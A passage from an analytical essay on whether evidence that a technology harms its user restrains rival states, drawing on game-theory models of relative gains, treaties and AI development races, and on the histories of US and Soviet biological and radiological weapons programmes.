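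However, their theory covers only states that want to arm if there is no deal. They set aside the other states because those need no agreement. In the worked example, these other states are the ones that believe h is above 10, and the case for evidence rests on them. The theory therefore can't show that evidence fails to restrain states. It does explain why it is so hard for inspections to make up for a shortage of evidence or a smaller harm.

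A state that stops for its own reasons may also get nothing in return. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't see that the programmes had stopped, and in 2002 its intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that they were continuing. Iraq had been skilled at concealment in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies.

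### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Realists would also drop the assumption that each state cares only about its own payoff. Suppose that a state subtracts from its own payoff a weight w times its rival's. Using the technology changes its own payoff by 10 − h and its rival's by −h, so the rival's loss now counts as a gain of wh. The total change is:

10 − h + wh = 10 − (1 − w)h

The state stops only when this is negative, which means that h must exceed 10/(1 − w).

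| Weight on the rival's payoff (w) | Harm above which the state stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 | no symmetric harm is enough |

At h = 12, for example, a state with w = 0.5 goes ahead, because it counts half of its rival's loss of 12 as a benefit, which outweighs its own net loss of 2. The formula may understate the problem for weapons, because it leaves out any harm that the state's gain of 10 does to the rival. If the rival also loses 10 whenever the state gains 10, the h needed to deter a state with w = 0.5 rises to 30.

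The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the realist position in a similar form. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives his formula as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. This is equivalent to the example with w = k/(1 + k). If a state minds the gap as much as it values its own gain, k = 1 and w = 0.5. No finite k makes w equal to 1.

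A binding commitment wouldn't help at w = 1 either. Two states with equal payoffs would each score 0 whether both used the technology or both held back, so neither would gain by signing. Such a state would hold back only if the harm to itself exceeded the harm to its rival by more than 10, so evidence that the technology harms everyone equally wouldn't restrain it.

People who think evidence can restrain states reply that few governments act on relative gains alone. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) treats a state's concern with relative gains as something that depends on the constraints the state faces, not as a fixed preference. If so, w might be high for a weapon that a rival could soon use in war, and close to zero for pollution.

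Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less when there are more competitors. In the worked example, this depends on whether the other competitors escape the damage. Suppose a third state escapes it, and the user subtracts w times the average payoff of its two rivals. Because two states that ruin each other both fall behind the third, the bar falls from 20 to 13.3 at w = 0.5, and is 20 at w = 1. If the damage reaches all three equally, adding the third state changes nothing. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof without the disputed assumptions.

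Evidence that lowers a government's estimate of the benefit may also restrain it, even if the state is very competitive. At h = 7 and w = 0.5, the state stops if it lowers its estimate of the technology's value to it from 10 to below 3.5. At w = 1, it stops if it concludes that the technology makes it worse off before counting the shared damage, just as a general who cares only about beating the enemy doesn't want a weapon that fails in battle.

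### Telling the two views apart

This reply brings the two views close together. If research convinces a government that a weapon doesn't work, a realist can say that the government gave up something useless. The weapon may even be useless because it harms its user, as with a germ that infects the soldiers who spread it. To separate the views, we need to know why officials thought little of the weapon. The evidence led to the restraint if it changed their minds by showing that the weapon endangered their own side. But if they had a better weapon for the same job, as a nuclear power that renounces germ warfare might, the evidence may have been only a convenient public justification.

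The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be a government giving up a weapon soon after learning that it harmed the state itself. The weapon would have to be one that the government's own officers rated as useful, that couldn't easily be replaced and that no treaty required the government to give up. The officers' rating should come from documents written before the evidence of harm arrived, because once a government has decided to drop a weapon, its officials have reason to understate its value and overstate its dangers.

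Comparing states can also help show whether evidence of self-inflicted harm or a weapon's usefulness drives the decision to stop using it. If evidence drives the decision, then among governments that value a weapon equally, those most exposed to harm from their own use should stop first. If usefulness drives it, governments with good substitutes should stop first, however exposed they are. The American aerosol ban fits both explanations, because the United States faced a large share of the harm and had a cheap substitute.

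Another sign is whether a government reconsiders when scientists lower their estimates of the harm. A government that stopped because of the harm should reconsider, while one that had no use for the technology anyway has no reason to. The aerosol ban stayed in place after some of the officials behind it lost confidence in the case for it, which fits the sceptical view better, although inertia could also explain it.

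Barrett's argument, by contrast, predicts that governments that accept the same evidence will carry on until an agreement makes stopping in their interest, and will then stop without having learned anything new about the harm. If they stop earlier, with no agreement in prospect, his argument doesn't explain why.

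## The view that more information can intensify competition

Sceptics think evidence of harm usually changes little, but others worry that publishing it can make matters worse. A warning may interest someone who wants to cause the harm. Research into who suffers may give the least affected state a reason to leave an agreement. A state that learns how close its rival is may take more risks to stay ahead.

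### Warnings that attract attackers

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal recovered the message from a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War. He said that although the weapons were dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying that anyone could easily make them from readily available materials. The next month he and Atef started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

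This is unusually direct evidence, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. But al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons didn't begin with his reading. A few months earlier, Osama bin Laden had publicly called acquiring them a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have led the group to biological weapons. The Western warnings may have directed a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards a cheap kind.

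The weapons attracted Zawahiri because they were said to be easy to make. Evidence that a weapon infects its user should make it less attractive, at least to a government with an army and a population to protect. A small group that expects to release a disease far from its own members has less to fear. States can also misread warnings by taking a rival's public concern about a weapon as cover for working on it, much as Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation of biological weapons.

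### Learning who loses least

Barrett's model of treaties treats all countries as identical. Other economists have asked what happens when countries differ but don't yet know how. The political scientist Oran Young argued that this ignorance can help negotiators, since a government that doesn't know whether it will gain or lose has reason to accept terms that would be fair to everyone. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reviews this "veil of uncertainty" argument and the attempts to test it with game theory.

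A hypothetical example shows how more information could break up an agreement. Three countries each decide how much pollution to clean up. Each unit cleaned up by any of them is worth b to a given country, and cleaning up q units costs the country doing it q²/2. Countries in the agreement choose the cleanup that is best for the members together, while a country outside chooses what is best for itself.

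Suppose each country expects b to be 1. If all three join, they clean up 3 units each, and each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, it cleans up only 1 unit and the other two cut back to 2 each. The country that left gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. These models usually assume that an indifferent country joins, so all three join.

Now suppose a study finds that b is 0.5 for one country, 1 for another and 1.5 for the third. The total is the same as before, but the countries have learned who suffers most from the pollution.

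| Value of each unit of cleanup to the country (b) | Payoff inside the full agreement | Payoff if it leaves and the others stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5.6 |

The least affected country leaves. The other two don't keep the agreement either, because the middle country would get 2.4 in a two-country agreement and 2.5 if everyone acted alone. An accurate study therefore prevents an agreement that would otherwise have formed, and the three countries' combined payoff falls from 13.5 to about 7.3.

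Kolstad describes a three-country model by Na and Shin with the same result, and a two-country model by Helm in which uncertainty makes an agreement on acid rain possible. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) report that in later models by Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, learning also led to worse outcomes, but they argue that such cases are the exception because the result depends on several assumptions.

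One is that countries can't pay each other. In the example, they need payoffs of 2.6, 4.5 and 5.6 to stay, or about 12.8 in total, and the full agreement produces 13.5. If the most affected country pays the least affected one 3, it keeps 6 and both do better than they would by leaving. When the countries thought they were identical, the agreement produced only what they needed to stay. So with payments, learning about their differences makes the agreement more secure. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) uses a more detailed climate model, with differences between world regions and payments between them, and reaches much more positive conclusions about learning.

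The timing of the information also matters. In the example, countries learn their shares of the damage before deciding whether to join. If they instead join first and learn before setting their cuts, they can base the cuts on what they learn without reconsidering membership. The example also assumes that the total damage is known and only its distribution is uncertain. If governments are also unsure of the total, research has the added benefit of helping them decide how much to clean up. Kolstad finds that uncertainty alone makes agreements smaller, and that learning can make them either larger or smaller.

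Historical evidence also counts against the idea that uncertainty helps countries agree. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper's study of international agreements on contagious disease, which concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits remained uncertain. Ignorance can also serve as an excuse for a government that wants to stay out of an agreement. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

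I would expect payments to be harder to arrange between military rivals than between polluters, since the money might pay for other weapons.

 They are not impossible, though: in the 1990s the United States paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons.

For a state acting alone, learning its own share of the harm can lead it either to stop using a technology or to start. Suppose two states would each gain 10 from using the technology, and one would suffer 12 from its own use and the other 2, but neither knows which. Each expects a harm of 7 and goes ahead. Once they learn their actual harms, the state facing 12 stops. If the harms were 16 and 6, each would expect 11 and hold back, and the state facing 6 would start once it learned its actual harm.

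### Races in which rivals can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though the model also applies to other races with a large prize for the winner. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works rather than causing a disaster.

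A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting it win. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and it could then expect no more than it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader were any safer, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.02, its safety level would be 0.04 and the chance of disaster would be 96%.

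A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether a rival is close. The weaker it is, the more it cuts its precautions. The more capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when both teams happen to be weak. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
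|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. When teams know their rival's capability in addition to their own, the risk rises in the first row and falls in the second. Capabilities vary widely in the first row, so two teams are more likely to be close together than to be both very weak, and seeing each other therefore does more harm. In the second row, all teams are fairly weak, and a team that can't see its rival cuts its precautions heavily. Lower enmity also lets a leader that can see its rival take more care.

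*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds luck to this model and applies it to states. A number m, which the paper calls decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. For the values the paper plots, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, so cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that can see it is far behind has even less reason to do it. When m is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory, so two states that discover they are close will both cut their precautions.

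But the extra danger may be small. *Racing to the Precipice* models the extreme case where the better performer always wins. At the same values of enmity and μ, its formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not rivals can see each other.

The paper illustrates its results with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper argues that credible information about Soviet capability might have prevented this race. But the United States learned the true numbers in 1961 and its arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that fear of being behind was not the only motive. The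 launch of Sputnik gave public proof of Soviet progress, but it had the opposite effect to the one Khrushchev wanted from his missile boasts. The United States was close behind and sped up its own satellite programme.

Evidence that a technology is possible can also encourage a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, while moderate uncertainty about this makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

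### Information about hazards

These results concern what rivals know about each other's capability, while evidence of self-inflicted harm concerns the disaster itself. When *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* varies the harm a disaster would cause, greater average harm never lowers expected safety, whatever the states know about capability. So in the same model that makes knowledge of a rival dangerous, evidence that a disaster would be worse than governments thought tends to make the race safer.

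The paper adds that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do, and that a democracy racing against an autocracy would reduce its own precautions in response. It supports the assumption about autocracies by noting that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is only indirect evidence about how governments treat dangerous technology.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with people. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player ahead faster but added to a risk that fell on that player. The experimenters varied the maximum risk across three versions, but participants' choices followed their position in the race more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Governments have advisers and more time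 to think, but this is close to a direct test of whether the prospect of greater harm to themselves makes competitors hold back, and it had little effect in this experiment.

It can also be hard to disclose a hazard without revealing a capability. A rival may learn from a detailed account of an accident what the technology can do and how far its owner has developed it.

### Sharing nuclear safeguards with rivals

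A state that knows how to prevent accidents has a selfish reason to share that knowledge with its rivals, because their accidents could harm it too. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States shared methods of making nuclear weapons safer and more secure.

In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech in 1962. The officials shared the idea but not the designs. The idea could be enough for a simple device, because Soviet engineers were able to develop their own locks.

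More advanced safeguards are part of the weapon itself, so explaining them may reveal how the weapon works. Specialists also pass on much of the necessary skill by working together. Ding argues that sharing these safeguards therefore depends on trust scientists have already built. American and Russian weapons laboratories had such ties in the 1990s and cooperated on warhead safety, storage and transport while keeping their designs secret.

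Sharing with China failed. American and Chinese laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Lack of interest on China's part was probably not the obstacle. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the 1970s. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

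After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect Pakistani nuclear sites but withheld its own locks, partly because they might reveal American designs. Pakistani officials worried that American devices could contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It recommends taking care that help with safety does not also advance China's capabilities, and suggests that risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer subjects for engagement than technical cooperation. A state can also trade knowledge for restraint, as in the pact modeled in *The IAEA Solution*, where the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether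 such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Better safeguards may also encourage states to use a technology more. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models how states decide when to deploy a risky technology, finds that this increased use can weaken or even reverse the benefit of a safety improvement. The nuclear locks may be an example. In 1960 members of Congress objected that the United States had too little control over the weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies. The locks helped answer that objection, and the weapons stayed in Europe.

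## Biological and radiological weapons: did evidence cause the restraint?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. No treaty required this, and no rival had offered anything in return. Bidgood and Revill, who draw on declassified papers, quote his explanation that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Nixon added that it might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He told the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited research to defensive work such as immunization.

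If Nixon meant what he said in his speech, the United States gave up a class of weapons because the harm could reach everyone, including Americans. But in the months before the speech, officials spent much of their time on other matters.

### Six months of review

Most of the public anger that led to the decision concerned chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which the Soviet Union denounced at disarmament talks as "a crime against humanity". At home the army faced criticism for testing the nerve agent VX in the open air and for dumping chemical weapons at sea. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the army's proving ground in Utah after a VX test. Several groups of scientists organised petitions, and one with 5,000 signatures called for a full policy review and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

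Foreign governments added to the pressure. In 1968 Britain suggested negotiating a ban on biological weapons first, because that alone might be easier to reach, and the next year it proposed a draft treaty. A group of non-aligned states wanted the United Nations to declare that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, also covered tear gas and herbicides. The United States had not ratified the protocol. In October 1969 its ambassador to the UN warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington didn't settle its position.

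The most prominent public warning of self-inflicted harm came from a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, including an American and a Soviet scientist. They reported in July 1969 that chemical or biological warfare would probably escalate and that "no one could say where the process would end". They also warned that a country using such weapons on a large scale would be in as much danger from the lasting effects as the country it attacked. These warnings were forecasts, because no state had yet used biological weapons on that scale.

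By then an American review was under way. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for one on 30 April, and Kissinger ordered it on 28 May. In a summary for the reviewers, National Security Council staff admitted that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, shows that the Defense Department was late with its contribution and that Kissinger had to extend the deadline. Officials from several agencies argued over a draft for 90 minutes at the end of October, then produced a 51-page report for the National Security Council.

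The most important technical judgment came from the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee thought biological weapons were potent and cheap to produce compared with chemical ones. But the biological weapons acted slowly, were less reliable in the field, had unpredictable effects and didn't keep well in storage. The committee concluded that they had little use on the battlefield and limited value for deterring or answering a strategic attack. It recommended that the United States stop making and stockpiling them but keep a defensive programme.

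The National Security Council met on 18 November and reached a similar view after considerable disagreement. It judged the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons to be "not great" and favoured ending the offensive biological programme while keeping a strong chemical arsenal, partly as a deterrent. According to the State Department's guide, most of the meeting was about chemical warfare. A week later, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) recorded the president's decision, which began by abolishing the official term "chemical and biological warfare". Laird had pressed for this in August because the term lumped together two separate programmes, one of which the government meant to keep.

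### Why the United States gave them up

The science advisers' finding seems to support both explanations of the decision, that officials feared harm to their own side and that they gave up weapons they could do without. Slow action, unreliability and a short shelf life make a weapon less useful even if it doesn't endanger the side using it. "Unpredictable" could mean that a cloud of germs might drift back over American troops, or only that a commander couldn't count on it to reach the enemy. The committee's conclusions were about military value, which suggests that its members were thinking mainly about whether the weapons would reach the enemy.

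By 1969, however, the United States had tested the weapons extensively on land and at sea, and had solved some of the problems of delivering and spreading them. Bidgood and Revill quote the historian Jeanne Guillemin's judgment that the army had "met the challenge of large-scale attack, at least by its own calculations". This counts against the simplest sceptical account, in which governments give up only weapons that don't work. But it doesn't support the claim that evidence of self-inflicted harm caused the restraint either, since tests that made officers more confident of delivering the agents would also have given them less reason to fear losing control.

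Another difficulty is that the American agents were unlikely to cause the global epidemic that Nixon described. The programme had concentrated on diseases such as anthrax and tularemia, which could kill large numbers of people directly exposed to them but rarely or never pass from one person to another. An epidemic was more likely if other countries responded with contagious diseases, a possibility that the UN experts' warning about escalation leaves open.

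The effect of the nuclear arsenal is easier to interpret. The United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, which worked faster and more reliably than germs, so biological weapons added little. In the worked example, the technology was worth 10 to its user. If another weapon does nearly the same job, the extra gain might be only 1, and a harm of 2 would be enough to make the state stop. Evidence of a fairly small danger could then have persuaded the United States to give up biological weapons, but only because the nuclear arsenal had already removed most of their benefit.

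Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons strongly supports the sceptics. The harm that Americans had seen at home, including the dead sheep and the munitions on the seabed, came from chemicals. Yet Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. If documented harm to the United States had driven his decision to renounce biological weapons, he should have given up chemical weapons first.

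Nixon also had to decide about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists may also be able to synthesize. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, while the State Department wanted to give them up. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, described the outcome more than half a century later in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He said Kissinger recommended that the United States renounce toxins made by organisms but allow those made by chemists. Nixon instead renounced them all in February 1970.

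Meselson's paper for Kissinger had a section on the president's authority and credibility, which repeated a newspaper's point that Nixon could hardly renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only thing that mattered to the president. The story is second-hand, and Meselson had reason to be proud of the result. Still, fear of an epidemic can't explain why Nixon gave up toxins, because they don't spread from person to person. Concern for his reputation is a plausible explanation, especially as the Joint Chiefs had no immediate use for them.

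The best case that self-inflicted harm caused the restraint rests on the spread of the weapons to other countries. In 1964 the CIA reported that any reasonably modern state, and even many less developed ones, would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability. Meselson had begun to worry about something similar the year before, as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, he asked why it was making anthrax spores, and an officer told him they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping strategic weapons expensive.

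By proving that a cheap weapon of mass destruction worked, the United States might help weaker states acquire one and lose some of its own advantage, even if it never used the weapon. This would be self-inflicted harm, though not through infection. But the CIA's assessment also suggests a limit to the argument. If other countries faced few obstacles anyway, American restraint would protect the United States only to the extent that they would otherwise have copied its methods or followed its example.

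The argument also depended on the nuclear arsenal. A state without expensive weapons has no such advantage to protect and may welcome a cheap alternative. The best evidence of self-inflicted harm therefore persuaded a government that could easily do without the weapon, and the records don't let us completely separate the influence of the evidence from that of the arsenal.

The timing leaves it unclear whether evidence caused the restraint. Meselson was making his case in 1963, but the government didn't act on it for six years. Some evidence of direct harm was even older. Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War had reportedly killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers. The United States obtained records of the Japanese programme after the war and continued with its own. By 1969 the British draft treaty and the protests over Vietnam had made the subject urgent, which suggests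 that politics mattered more than any new finding. But Meselson had also gained access to Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. When they met by chance at Boston airport after Nixon's election, Kissinger asked him what to do about the weapons. Haas would expect experts to gain influence this way, through a contact in government when officials had to make a decision.

Nixon's own beliefs are harder to establish. He usually left arms control to his departments and advisers, according to the State Department's *Note on Sources*, although the White House took part in this decision. Bidgood and Revill say that his memoirs don't mention the renunciation, and that declassified documents suggest he was privately dismissive of the later treaty banning biological weapons. He also wanted to be seen as a peacemaker. All of this makes it seem less likely that he had become convinced germ warfare threatened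 future generations. It isn't conclusive, however, because he could have thought the treaty worthless and still considered the weapons dangerous.

On balance, the United States gave up biological weapons mainly because it could do without them. Fear that cheap weapons would spread probably contributed, but there is little sign that the danger of infecting their own side influenced officials. The government still sacrificed a working capability, and did so without waiting for other states.

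### The Soviet response

Soviet diplomacy changed after the American announcement. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and by the end of March 1971 it had submitted its own draft. The two governments then negotiated mostly between themselves, weakened the British proposal considerably, and released identical texts in August 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the State Department.

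The Soviet government had its own reasons to negotiate, so we can't conclude that American restraint persuaded it to follow. Its relations with China had deteriorated, the arms race was expensive, and it wanted talks with Washington on nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill suggest that both superpowers used the biological negotiations as a step toward those talks. Signing the convention could serve these purposes whether or not Moscow meant to comply.

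The Soviet Union did not comply. After signing, it expanded its existing work into the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Soviet scientists also prepared smallpox and plague as weapons. Both can spread from person to person, so they were far more likely to spread back to the Soviet Union than the diseases in the American arsenal were to spread back to the United States.

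Soviet leaders had direct evidence of the danger. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials told the public and foreign governments that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson, who had at first found this explanation plausible, later led a team that traced the cases to a plume of spores from the laboratory. The authorities moved anthrax production to a more remote site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and continued the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

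Someone had measured the harm, it had fallen on Soviet citizens, and senior officials knew the cause. They hid the harm and reduced the risk of another accident in a large city. Like the American officials who fitted locks to nuclear weapons, they learned to manage the technology without giving it up. The evidence failed to restrain them at the last of the six links described earlier, when those in power weighed the harm against the gain.

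The Soviets may have seen more to gain from biological weapons than the Americans had. During the 1970s, new methods of altering genes raised the possibility of more effective biological weapons. Soviet scientists who wanted money for a neglected field could argue that the military must not fall behind. A judgment that biological weapons had little value in 1969 might not have applied to those a state could hope to build ten years later.

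Soviet officers also doubted that the United States had stopped, although Washington had tried to show that it had. The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, and the press reported on the work. Washington also invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted. Bidgood and Revill quote the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who say the information "was unquestionably available to and monitored by" Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers. Yet Sergei Rogov, director of a Russian institute that studies the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed the assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them.

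Rogov attributed this to the Cold War mentality, but the officers also had more specific grounds for suspicion. The United States kept a defensive research programme, as its announcement said it would, and defensive researchers have to grow dangerous organisms and study how they spread. An outsider can't easily tell that work from preparations for an attack. Routine inspections might have helped, but the convention didn't provide for them. Soviet officers who were hiding a weapons programme behind civilian institutes may also have assumed that the Americans would do the same.

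They would have found some support for this in 1975, when a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA employees had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was trivial compared with the Soviet programme, and the revelation came too late to explain its expansion. But it showed that some laboratories might not carry out even a sincere presidential decision.

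But distrust can't be the whole explanation. American assurances mattered only if Soviet leaders still saw an advantage in having the weapons, or in not being the only side without them. Their response suggests they never accepted the conclusion the UN experts had urged on all governments, even though a Soviet scientist helped write it.

The case therefore counts heavily against the claim that evidence can be enough. The two superpowers had much the same scientific warning and both had large nuclear arsenals, yet the Soviet Union expanded its work after the United States stopped. Meselson's argument for keeping cheap strategic weapons away from weaker states applied to the Soviet Union too. It may have seemed less pressing to Soviet leaders because their programme was secret, and a secret programme draws less attention to the weapon than a public one.

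A binding commitment did not restrain them either. The treaty made it illegal to have the weapons but gave other states little chance of detecting a breach, so a government that wanted to cheat risked little. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of agreements without inspections better than it fits the idea that signing a treaty changes what a state wants.

The difference between the two countries was probably partly political. American officials faced petitions, newspaper editorials and congressional hearings, while Soviet officials could suppress the facts about an outbreak that killed dozens of people. But two countries are too few to conclude that autocracies in general ignore such evidence, and the Soviet Union itself had already given up another weapon without a treaty.

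### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. People now associate the idea with terrorists and "dirty bombs", but the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes in the 1940s and 1950s to develop radiological weapons for their armies. Both countries tested the weapons and then abandoned them. *Death Dust*, by Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, compares the two programmes. Bidgood explained the findings in *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published the study.

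The American radiological weapons programme began in the early 1940s and ended around 1954. Scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, promoted it at first. Parts of the military then took it up because it promised them a new role. Soviet scientists suggested radiological weapons in 1941, but their superiors rejected the idea. Serious Soviet work began only between about 1948 and 1950, after Soviet intelligence had learned of the American programme, and ended around 1958.

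Nuclear weapons were a major reason both programs ended. At first each country pursued radiological, chemical and nuclear weapons side by side. Once they had powerful nuclear arsenals, including thermonuclear bombs, they lost interest in the less capable radiological weapons. Bidgood calls this a substitution effect. She also suggests that planners may have preferred weapons that resemble conventional bombs and bullets.

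The weapons were also harder to make than their supporters had expected. Neither country found a good way to spread the radioactive material where it wanted. The Americans chose an isotope called tantalum-182, but only one reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, could produce it. Half of any tantalum-182 decays in about 115 days, so roughly a ninth of a stockpile would remain after a year. The army would have needed a constant supply, and would have had to compete with the nuclear weapons programme for the reactor.

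In the American system, fairly junior officials and scientists could build support for an idea, whereas the Soviet programme depended on powerful individuals and declined after they died or retired. As far as the documents show, Washington never knew that the Soviet programme existed, so it can't have stopped in return for Soviet restraint. Moscow knew about the American programme, probably overestimated it, and stopped after the Americans did.

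Soviet leaders responded to the quiet end of the American radiological weapons programme by ending their own, but they expanded their biological work after an American renunciation that was public and partly open to visitors. They may have trusted their own intelligence more than an announcement. The simpler explanation is that radiological weapons had disappointed them, while biological ones still seemed promising.

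Bidgood says that the Soviet tests were "really damaging for the personnel who were involved", and that neither government is likely to have foreseen this when it began. She lists the harm among the unexpected difficulties that favoured nuclear weapons, but she doesn't describe a decision in which officials cited the injuries as a reason to stop. A record of such a decision may exist, because far fewer Soviet documents are available than American ones, which the Clinton administration declassified in large numbers in the 1990s.

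Even so, the injuries are unlikely to have been decisive. Nuclear tests also exposed soldiers and civilians to radiation, and both governments kept testing nuclear weapons because they valued them more than radiological ones. The American ethical debate concerned harm to the people under attack, not to the United States. Opponents called radiological weapons insidious and compared them to poison gas. Supporters replied that an army could warn inhabitants to leave before using the weapons to close off an area.

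Self-inflicted harm was therefore at most a minor reason for ending the Soviet programme, and Bidgood doesn't list it among the reasons for ending the American one. Radiological weapons show that rivals can abandon a dangerous technology without a treaty, inspections or even much knowledge of each other's plans. But they fit the sceptical view more closely than biological weapons do, because their makers had found them ineffective as well as dispensable. The two governments jointly proposed a ban in 1979, about two decades after they had lost interest in the weapons, but negotiators in Geneva never completed it.

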